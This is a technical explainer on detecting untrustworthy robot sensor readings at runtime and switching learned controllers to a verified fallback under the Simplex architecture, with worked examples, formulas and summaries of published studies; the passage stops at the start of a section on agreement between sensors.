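# Detecting anomalous observations at runtime and switching robots to a safe fallback

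## What an observation detector with a fallback does

An observation detector with a fallback is a safety mechanism for robots that run on learned controllers. The detector is a program that computes an anomaly score from the robot's sensor readings at each time step. The score is meant to rise as the readings become less trustworthy, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After an alarm, the robot either switches to a simpler controller or stops.

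Engineers add an observation detector with a fallback because a learned controller can stay within a safety limit throughout training and still violate it when it receives new kinds of sensor readings. This can happen because of how the limit is incorporated into training.

### The constrained agent and its cost budget

Reinforcement learning produces a controller, called a policy, by trial and error: the policy acts and collects a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that it collects more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which accrues whenever the robot does something its designers want to prevent, such as crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed. Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A constrained agent is a policy $\pi$ that solves

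$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ (slightly below one) gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the cost budget. Recent work keeps this form. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the same expected limit for policies that learn from recorded data, alongside a stricter test that each single state must pass.

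The budget limits the average cost per episode, so some episodes may exceed it as long as others stay below it. The average is taken over the episodes that the policy produces when it receives its usual readings. With different readings, the policy takes different actions and reaches different states, and training did not limit the cost of those episodes.

A well-trained agent also has little room for added cost. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that when breaking the constraint would earn more reward, the best policy (from a slightly enlarged class of policies) uses exactly its cost budget, so any added cost puts it over. The paper also derives an upper bound on the cost when readings are off by at most $\epsilon$ and the policy responds smoothly to its input. The bound falls to the budget as $\epsilon$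 goes to zero, but it is loose elsewhere. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a disturbance that shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most one percentage point, the bound allows an excess of about 980 times the maximum cost of a single step, while a robot that incurred the maximum cost at every step forever would accumulate only 100 times that amount.

### Observations, true states and what goes wrong between them

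A robot's true state is its actual position and speed and the actual positions of the things around it. The observation is what the sensors and perception software report. A policy selects an action based on the observation, but the action's consequences, including the cost, depend on the true state. This distinction matters only when the observation differs from the true state, which can happen for three reasons.

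A sensor fault is a failure in the device or in the link to it, such as a frozen reading, a constant offset, or a late message. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on systems that override unsafe control commands, mentions two simple software checks for such faults. One watches for missing "heartbeat" signals from components, and the other tests whether incoming values lie in a reasonable range. A frozen sensor can pass the range check indefinitely because each value looks normal on its own.

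In a natural shift, the sensor works as designed but the surroundings have changed. The camera accurately captures rain, darkness or an unfamiliar object, but the perception network produces the wrong output because its training data contained nothing similar. Such an image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) observation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives new objects in the scene as a typical example. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless. An oddly coloured sky, for example, may not affect a drone's estimate of nearby obstacles. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) therefore argues for judging OOD inputs by their effect on the robot's downstream decisions.

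Rain also makes a road slippery, which changes how a car moves rather than what its sensors report. An observation detector helps with such a change only if the sensor readings change too. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers changes of this kind, in the dynamics and the cost. It bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state by a baseline plus a term proportional to the size of the change.

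In deliberate falsification, an attacker chooses the false readings. The attacker can alter the data directly or, as Nesti and colleagues point out, place printed patches or 3D-printed objects in the camera's view. Attackers can also keep the detector's statistic below its threshold, which is called a zero-alarm attack.

Liu and colleagues measured how much damage falsified readings can do. They trained constrained agents to control a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" in two tasks. One was to run fast between two boundaries under a speed limit, and the other was to circle inside a restricted zone. The attacker could change each component of the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Within that limit, it chose the observation that would lead the policy to the action with the highest expected reward.

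Maximising somebody else's reward can be harmful, because any policy that earns more than the best safe policy is, by definition, unsafe. In the car's running task, the mean cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. The reward rose in four of the six combinations of robot and task, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have noticed nothing wrong in those four. It fell in the car's and the drone's circling tasks (from 447 to 296 and from 707 to 122), although the cost rose there as well.

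These figures come from simulations in which the attacker had access to the policy and its estimates of future reward. Random errors of the same size generally did less harm, so the figures are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary sensor noise. Training can also make agents more resistant. When Liu and colleagues exposed agents to attacks during training, the cost under attack in the car's running task dropped to 0.04 or less, but the agents lost about a tenth of their normal reward. In the car's circling task, the loss was nearer 40 percent. Such training prepares an agent for errors up to the size it met in training. A distance sensor can be wrong by a metre or more, which can be far outside that range, and a detector is meant to catch those larger errors as well.

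### The Simplex architecture

The idea of keeping a trusted controller in reserve predates learned policies. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, for factories and defence systems whose operators kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt the plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explained why running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

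Their alternative, Simplex, lets the old and new controllers produce different outputs as long as both meet the same safety requirements. The new controller runs the plant, and a trusted one takes over if the plant approaches the edge of its safe operating range. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum and inviting the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

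Sha later summarized the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, read it as a general recipe for combining two algorithms so that the whole keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts the data, a small checker confirms that the output is sorted, and a slow, verified program takes over if the output is wrong or late. His real-world example was the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal flight controller is backed up by a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

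A Simplex architecture today has three parts:

- the learned policy (or another complex controller), which performs well and comes without a safety guarantee;
- the fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do no more than stop the robot;
- the switching logic, which decides at each moment which of them drives.

Nesti and colleagues built this arrangement for a rotary pendulum and a small rover, but left out-of-distribution detection to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement as the final safeguard for robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

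### State-based and observation-based triggers

It is much harder to check whether a steering command is correct than whether a list is sorted. Sha therefore proposed a state-based trigger, which lets the robot execute a command if the fallback controller could still keep the system stable from the resulting state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy all safety constraints, and recoverable states as the admissible states from which the fallback controller can keep the system recoverable indefinitely. The switching logic shrinks the recoverable set by a margin, to allow for how far the system can move in one time step, and switches to the fallback when the state leaves the smaller set. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it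 has not hit anything yet, but the state is not recoverable because braking cannot prevent a crash.

Among the variants, *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, reads the current state at fixed intervals and sets the mode from it, while the switching logic in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a predicted state. All the variants need to know the state, and Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's states are observable and controllable. The variants also need a correct model of how the system moves. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warned that physical failures can change the dynamics so much that the original design no longer works.

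A robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/2a = 1$ metre to stop, so its designers set the state-based trigger to fire at 1.2 metres. If a fault makes the distance sensor read 0.6 metres too long, the trigger fires when the true distance is 0.6 metres, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. If the sensor reads 1.5 metres too long, the reading is still 1.5 metres at impact, so the trigger never fires. The brakes work, the switching rule is correct, and the proof that the robot always stops in time is valid, but the proof assumes that the distance reading is accurate. The learned policy receives the same faulty reading, so it also lacks the information it needs to slow down in time.

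An observation-based trigger fires when the sensor readings look untrustworthy, wherever the robot appears to be. Suppose the robot also counts its wheel turns. When the 1.5-metre fault begins, the measured distance jumps up by more than a metre within a tenth of a second, while the wheel count shows 0.2 metres of progress towards the wall. Driving towards a fixed wall cannot cause that jump, so the detector can raise an alarm while there is still room to brake. However, this check cannot detect an offset that has been present since the robot was switched on, because the readings then shrink at exactly the rate expected from the wheel count.

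*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses an observation-based monitor on a drone to start the fallback when the learned perception system becomes unreliable. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to support this by reporting an "unknown" or "degraded" status instead of passing on a doubtful estimate.

The two triggers cover different failures, and a robot may well need both. An observation detector has no anomaly to detect if a learned policy steers into a wall while the sensor readings are good. Its alarm is also of little use if the fallback controller depends on the failed sensor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires the safety case for a Simplex system to examine sensors shared between the controllers. A robot can brake to a halt in front of a wall without a distance reading,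 but a drone needs some knowledge of what is below it to land. Designers first have to determine the fallback's recovery region, which is the set of states it can handle with the sensors that remain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that does the opposite and stops the safety system from acting when sensor data is bad. This makes sense in a fighter jet with a pilot, because an automatic manoeuvre based on false data could fly the jet into the ground. A robot whose learned policy uses the same false data has no pilot, so blocking the safety system leaves the least reliable component controlling the robot.

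### Switching and safety filters

With switching, either the learned policy or the fallback controller has full control of the robot. A safety filter instead checks every action and changes it as little as possible. In the common version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the action closest to the policy's choice among those that keep the robot in a safe set. For the robot and the wall, a filter would limit the speed to $\sqrt{2ax}$, which falls gradually as the distance $x$ shrinks.

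Opinions differ on whether switching or filtering is better. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter (abrupt back-and-forth changes) and say that filters intervene more smoothly but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of filters and prefers Simplex for systems with limited computing power. The choice matters less for corrupted readings, because the filter also computes its limit from the estimated state. At a true distance of 0.25 metres, the robot should move at no more than 1 metre per second. If the sensor reads 1.5 metres too long, the filter permits about 2.6 metres per second.

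### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

Hobbs and colleagues divide a safety monitor's errors into false alarms and missed detections. For a moving robot, the timing of the alarm also matters, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples again use the robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a fault that adds 1.5 metres to the distance reading.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
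| Correct alarm | The readings are bad and the alarm leaves the fallback enough time | The fault begins 5 metres from the wall, the alarm comes 0.2 seconds later, and the robot stops with 3.6 metres to spare |
| False alarm | The alarm comes although the readings are good | A person steps out of the sensor's beam, the distance jumps (correctly), and the robot stops for nothing |
| Miss | The readings are bad and no alarm comes | The offset was present from the start, and the robot hits the wall at full speed |
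| Late alarm | The alarm comes when the fallback can no longer succeed | The fault begins 1.5 metres from the wall, the alarm takes 0.4 seconds, and the robot has 0.7 metres left when it needs 1 |

A test that records only whether the detector raised an alarm would count the late alarm as a success, even though the robot in that example still hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second. A miss rate meant to measure safety therefore has to count late alarms as misses.

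## Designing the fallback before the detector

Whether an alarm comes too late depends on the fallback as well as the detector. The robot in the earlier examples needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If it carries a tall load and can brake at only half the usual rate without tipping the load over, it needs 2 metres, and the alarm has to come half a second earlier. An engineer who chooses the detector before the fallback does not know this deadline, so they cannot tell whether a detection delay of 0.3 seconds is acceptable.

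The fallback also determines which sensors have to keep working. The design therefore starts with four steps:

1. List the fallback measurements, which are the sensor signals that stay trustworthy when the main perception system fails.
2. Find a recovery region, which is a set of safe states in which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely using only those measurements.
3. Prove or check that the fallback reaches the recovery region, and work out how long it takes.
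4. Restrict normal operation so that the recovery region stays within reach.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that plan with learned models of their surroundings, recommends that developers report similar items, including the states in which the robot can stop, the maximum latency and the sensors involved.

### Fallback measurements and recovery regions

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone, puts these steps into mathematical form. The robot's true state $x_t$ changes according to

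$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the command and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that stays within a known set $W$. A learned perception system supplies an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the state. The robot also receives a fallback measurement $y_t = g(x_t)$, which covers only part of the state but stays correct throughout. In the paper's drone examples, $y_t$ contains the tilt and velocity from internal sensors. The position comes from a camera, so the drone loses it when vision fails.

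A recovery region $X_R$ is a set of safe states with a recovery policy $\pi_R$ that satisfies

$$f\big(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w\big) \in X_R \quad \text{for all } x \in X_R,\; w \in W.$$

A robot that starts in the region and follows the policy stays there regardless of the disturbance. Control engineers call such a region robust positive invariant. Unusually, the policy here receives only $g(x)$, not the full state.

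A landed drone with its motors off meets this condition without knowing its position. A drone hovering in a bounded airspace does not, because wind can push it sideways, at about 0.33 metres per second in the simulations, and it cannot tell from its tilt and velocity readings how far it has drifted. In open air, the drone can instead climb away, and all heights above 2 metres form a recovery region under a policy that keeps it level and rising.

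The definition treats the fallback measurement as exact, but real gyroscopes and speed sensors have errors. A designer has to allow for these errors with a larger disturbance set or a smaller recovery region.

### Two plans with the same first command

Model predictive control (MPC) computes a short plan at every time step and executes only the first command. Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans at once. The nominal plan carries out the task using the perception system's estimate, and the fallback plan leads to the recovery region using only the fallback measurement.

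Before any planning, the designer chooses a perception error set $E$, the set of estimation errors $x_t - \hat{x}_t$ that count as normal. Any error outside $E$ is a perception fault. In the drone examples, the estimated position may be off by up to 5 centimetres in each direction. A large $E$ makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, because the planner must allow for more uncertainty. With a small $E$, more ordinary errors count as faults, so the fallback starts more often.

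From $E$ and $W$, the planner computes $R_k$, a set that contains every state the robot could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan. It then looks for the nominal plan with the lowest cost that satisfies

$$R_k \subseteq X \;\; (k = 0, \dots, T), \qquad R_{T+1} \subseteq X_R, \qquad u_0 = u_0^F,$$

where $X$ is the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints, and $u_0$ and $u_0^F$ are the first commands of the nominal and the fallback plan. A further condition keeps the fallback commands within the limits of the motors.

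Because both plans have the same first command, the robot is still following both after executing it. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot ignores the new estimate and continues with the second command of the fallback plan. When the fallback plan ends, the robot is in the recovery region and the recovery policy takes over.

The paper's first theorem assumes that the planning problem has a solution at the start, when there is no alarm, and that the estimation error stays in $E$ at every step before the alarm. Under these assumptions, the robot satisfies its constraints at all times, including after the alarm.

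The proof is by induction. At each step without an alarm, the planner can build a new fallback plan by dropping the command just executed and adding one step of the recovery policy at the end. This plan is valid because the sets $R_k$ computed from the new estimate lie inside the earlier ones and the recovery policy keeps the robot in the recovery region. The planner therefore has a fallback plan as long as the estimates are good. When the alarm comes, the robot uses the last plan it made from a good estimate.

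The theorem requires the alarm to come no later than the first step with a perception fault, because one step later the planner has already used a bad estimate. Sinha and colleagues limit the probability of missing this deadline by calibrating the alarm threshold, which they test on a simulated taxiing aircraft (see "Setting the alarm threshold"). Computing $R_k$ exactly is also practical only for simple models. For linear models, the planning problem becomes a quadratic program that standard software solves quickly. For nonlinear models, Sinha and colleagues sample possible trajectories instead, which only approximates the sets in the theorem.

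### The drone and the road

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with simpler planners on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. A fallback plan covers 11 time steps of 0.15 seconds each, or 1.65 seconds in total. When the camera fails, the position estimate becomes a random value between −10 and 10 metres.

In the first example, the drone tries to land using its camera, and the fallback is to abort and climb away. When vision fails after 1.5 seconds, the drone crashes if it uses an ordinary robust planner, which allows for wind and small position errors but not for a failed camera. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it aborts the landing and climbs away safely.

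In the second example, the drone has to cross a road to reach a goal on the far side, flying in an airspace 20 metres wide and 4 metres high. It cannot climb away without leaving the airspace, so its only fallback is to land anywhere except on the two-metre-wide road. The recovery region therefore has two separate parts, one on each side of the road. At each step, the software solves the planning problem once for each part and picks the feasible solution with the lower objective value.

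As the drone approaches the road, it can always land on the near side. It slows down and crosses only when the planner has found a trajectory that ends on the far side. Wind can shift the drone by about half a metre during a fallback plan, so the plan has to aim well clear of the road's edge.

The comparison planner computes a landing only after the fault, starting from the same last good position estimate as Fallback-Safe MPC. Its earlier commands took no account of where the drone could land, so safe ground is out of reach when the camera fails, and the drone comes down on the road.

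The example departs slightly from the theorem because the recovery region is not strictly invariant for the estimated positions. When the drone has landed right beside the road, a 5-centimetre error can place its estimated position on the road. Sinha and colleagues therefore also start the fallback whenever the planner finds no solution, although this never happened in their simulations. The drone examples use a hypothetical camera and a perfect detector, so they test the planning but not the detection.

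Keeping a fallback available restricts what the robot can do and reduces performance, as the drone's slower approach to the road shows. *RAYA* (2026) is designed to apply these restrictions only where they matter. A learned model predicts the smallest safety margin the robot would have during a recovery, and the controller tightens its constraints as that margin shrinks. The prediction can be wrong, particularly if it depends on the readings that have become untrustworthy.

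### Three ways to check a fallback

Engineers traditionally verify a fallback controller offline by computing its region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it brings the robot back to its target. A common method uses $V(x) = x^\top P x$, which measures how far the state is from the target. If $V$ decreases wherever $0 < V(x) \le c$, the robot cannot leave the ellipsoid $V(x) \le c$ once it is inside. At runtime, the robot only has to compute $V(x)$ and compare it with $c$. For nonlinear systems, though, the ellipsoid can be much smaller than the true region, which makes the robot switch to the fallback earlier than it needs to.

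In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) extend offline verification to a fallback that follows a moving reference, such as a racing car's recovery line. They certify a tube around the reference and prove that, after a switch, the robot's distance from the reference, measured in a suitable metric, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$. Designers can use the rate $\gamma$ to estimate recovery time. At a rate of 1 per second, the distance falls to a tenth of its starting value within about 2.3 seconds. They used the method on a full-scale autonomous racing car, which repeatedly recovered from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip in the rain.

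A second approach checks the fallback at runtime. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does this without verifying either controller in advance. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller extends it into a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe. A decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system would stay safe throughout and could then repeat the last command forever without becoming unsafe. An accepted sequence replaces the previously stored one. If the module rejects the new sequence or runs out of time, the system executes the next command of the stored sequence.

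Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. They tested the design on simulated robots that had to swap places across a circle. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed sequence 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724, above the required minimum of 1.7.

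The aircraft tests used simulated F-16s that flew towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. The smallest separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex kept a smallest separation of 1,500.5 feet.

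Online checking needs a fast and accurate model. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a computer simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it covers only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The system stays safe if the check runs out of time, but it follows the stored sequence more often. Whether a sequence stays safe forever also depends on the setting. The robots' sequences end with them coasting apart in straight lines, which is safe on an endless plane but would fail in a room with walls.

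The third approach combines offline and online work. Jäger and colleagues, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), applied it to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. The robot's fallback is a simple path-following controller, whose ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a region of attraction for each range offline, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and intersects only the regions that apply. On a gentle bend, the resulting region is larger than one that also has to cover sharp bends in both directions.

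The robot also has two versions of the fallback controller. The slower one can recover from a wider range of states, so the robot can start with it and then change to the faster one. In simulation, having both versions let the main controller stray an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one version was available.

To test the design, Jäger and colleagues injected faults that reversed the main controller's turning command. When the simulation used the same equations as the offline proof, the robot stayed within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs, even though the switching logic looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. That short look-ahead failed in Gazebo, a more realistic simulator that included wheel slip, and on the physical robot. The table gives the largest deviations on circular paths.

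| Look-ahead | Gazebo | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each fallback controller alone kept the physical robot within 0.94 metres. The violations occurred when the robot could switch between the two controllers, which was meant to improve recovery. Jäger and colleagues then used a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds to protect the robot from a neural network trained to imitate human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres and the fallback activated about once per run. The proof applied to the equations, not the physical robot, so the researchers had to find a sufficient margin by experiment.

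These faults affected the commands, but the robot's position estimate kept working. All three approaches need that estimate to decide whether the robot can still recover. The path-following fallback also uses the estimate to steer, so it cannot take over when localisation fails. A stored command sequence is more useful then, because the robot can execute it without any readings. But a false position could lead the decision module to replace a good sequence with a bad one, so the detector would have to block replacements from the first false reading.

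### When stopping is unsafe

Many designs use a stop as the fallback because a stationary robot is easy to analyse. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has four fallbacks in a fixed order: braking, backing up to an earlier state, planning again, and calling a human operator. The design treats braking as always available because it assumes that engineers have verified this fallback offline for every state in which the robot operates.

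That assumption fails for some robots. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the F-16s in the Black-Box Simplex study start with a stored sequence that keeps them flying in non-intersecting circles. A robot arm may be holding something when the alarm comes. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a mug, which the robot can set down only if a suitable surface is within reach. The robot may need the failed camera to find that surface.

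For a car, where it stops matters as much as how fast it is moving. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the usual goal, a "minimal risk condition" such as a stop on the road shoulder. The review's formal definition resembles a recovery region because it assumes that a controller can keep the car in the chosen set of states. A car parked in a traffic lane also meets this assumption, but other vehicles can hit it, and robots in service have caused harm by stopping in the wrong place (see "Evidence from aircraft, cars and robots in service"). Designers can exclude such places from the recovery region, as in the road-crossing example, but the car then has to keep an acceptable stopping place within reach during normal driving.

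When no verified option is left, *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, brakes cautiously. According to its documentation, this braking does not carry the same assurance as a trajectory that has passed the system's checks. A safety analysis should treat such a stop as damage limitation, because nobody has shown that it ends in a safe state.

### When the fallback needs the failed sensor

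The list of fallback measurements should cover everything each signal depends on, because two cameras on one power supply, for example, can fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* recommends examining shared power supplies, processors, communication links and memory in the safety case, as well as shared sensors.

If the fallback needs information from the failed sensor, the most direct remedy is to give it another source. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that identical copies can share a design fault, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Fog that blinds one camera will probably blind a second, but a radar may still detect the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection itself, aiming for verifiable collision avoidance when the main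 detection system fails.

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, describes BFT++, a method in which the backup controller receives the same inputs as the primary one after a short delay. If an input crashes the primary controller, the backup can discard that input before processing it. This helps only with inputs that cause a visible failure. A distance reading that is 1.5 metres too long doesn't crash the primary controller, so the backup would accept it unless a detector raised an alarm within the delay.

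A robot can also do without the sensor for a short time. The drone does this when it lands using its last good position, its tilt and its velocity. The uncertainty grows every second, which limits how long such a fallback can last. In one of the multi-robot tests, Mehmood and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1 in each robot's starting position and speed. Over a three-second sequence, the speed error alone adds 0.3 to the uncertainty in position, because the stored commands do not correct for it. The decision module computed these growing uncertainty sets for seven robots in about 1.5 milliseconds, so a robot could check at every step whether a blind manoeuvre still fits in the free space around it.

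If the robot has no second sensor and a blind manoeuvre would take too long, a better detector cannot solve the problem, because the robot has no safe response to the alarm. The designer has to add a sensor, or keep the robot slow enough and close enough to a safe stopping place to stop safely after a short blind manoeuvre.

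## Choosing what the detector measures

Once designers know which sensors the fallback can rely on and how much time it needs, they can choose an anomaly score for the other sensors. Every score compares the current reading with the training data, a prediction from earlier readings, another sensor, or the behaviour of the policy. The choice of comparison limits what the detector can catch, because no alarm threshold can detect a fault that leaves the score unchanged.

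### Distance from the training data

The simplest scores measure how far a single reading lies from the readings in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those readings. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of anomaly scores for reinforcement learning, write it as

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu),$$

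where $x_t$ is the reading and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

The covariance matrix lets the score detect unusual combinations of readings, even when each reading is normal on its own. Suppose a robot normally slows down near walls, so its distance and speed readings have a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are one standard deviation below their means, the score is about 1. If the distance is one standard deviation below its mean and the speed is one above, the score is 20.

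The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If they form two clouds, a point halfway between them can get a low score even though the training data contain nothing like it. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem. It estimates the probability density $\hat p(x_t)$ from nearby training points, and the detector uses $-\log \hat p(x_t)$ as the score. The estimate becomes unreliable and slow to compute when a reading has many dimensions.

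Camera images have far too many dimensions for either method unless another program summarises them first. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to do this. One half, $f$, compresses the image, and the other half, $g$, tries to reconstruct it. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - g(f(x_t)) \rVert^2 .$$

An autoencoder trained only on normal images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy used this idea in 2017 on a robot that navigated from camera images using a neural network. When the autoencoder reconstructed an image poorly, the robot stopped relying on the network and returned to a more cautious way of driving. The method can fail because a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar images well.

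### Predictions of the next reading

None of these scores can detect a sensor that freezes at a normal value. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its distance sensor freezes when the wall is 4 metres away. Distances in the training data have a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the frozen reading has a Mahalanobis score of $(4-5)^2/2^2 = 0.25$, which is lower than the average score of the training data.

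A transition score compares each reading with a prediction based on the previous reading and the robot's action. If the robot approaches an object at 2 metres per second, the distance reading should shrink by 0.2 metres in each 0.1-second step. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, an unchanged reading scores $(0.2/0.05)^2 = 16$.

| Time since the freeze | True distance | Reading | Single-reading score | Transition score |
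|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 3.8 m | 4.0 m | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m | 4.0 m | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 0.25 | 16 |

The robot needs 1 metre to stop, so the alarm has to come within 1.5 seconds. The transition score rises after 0.1 seconds, while the single-reading score never changes. But if the robot were standing still, the transition score would also stay at zero, and the fault would go undetected until the robot moved.

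Most robots move in more complicated ways, so engineers train a model to make the prediction. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of several neural networks that predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Each network $m$ outputs a probability distribution, from which the detector draws several samples $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$. The score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest sample:

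$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Using the nearest sample avoids false alarms when an action has several possible outcomes. If a wheel may or may not slip, a reading that fits either outcome gets a low score.

Ensemble disagreement uses the same kind of networks differently. It measures how far their predictions $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m)}$ lie from the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

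$$z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \hat s_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2 .$$

The networks tend to disagree where they had little training data, so the score is useful for detecting unfamiliar situations. But it doesn't use the observed next state. With the frozen distance sensor, all the networks would predict about 3.8 metres, because a distance of 4 metres at that speed is common in the training data, and the score would stay low while the robot drove into the wall.

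### The residual of a Kalman filter

A one-step prediction can miss a fault that causes only a small error in each step. If the robot approaches the wall at 0.2 metres per second, a frozen reading is off by 0.02 metres per step and gets a transition score of 0.16.

A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating a state from noisy readings, can accumulate these small errors. At each step, it predicts the state from a model of the robot's motion and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading. The residual $r_t$ is the difference between the reading $y_t$ and the reading the filter expected:

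$$r_t = y_t - C\hat x_{t|t-1}, \qquad z_t = r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t .$$

Here $\hat x_{t|t-1}$ is the predicted state, $C$ converts a state into the reading it should produce, and $S_t$ is the covariance of the residual when nothing is wrong.

Suppose the filter corrects one tenth of the residual at each step. The filter's estimate keeps moving towards the wall while the frozen sensor's reading stays the same. The residual grows from 0.02 metres towards 0.2 metres and gets three quarters of the way there in 1.3 seconds.

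The filter has the opposite problem with a sudden, constant error. If the distance reading jumps by 1.5 metres, the residual is also 1.5 metres at first. The filter then adapts to the false readings, and after 2 seconds the residual is only 0.18 metres. If the detector misses the error in the first second or two, only a small residual is left to detect.

### Agreement between sensors

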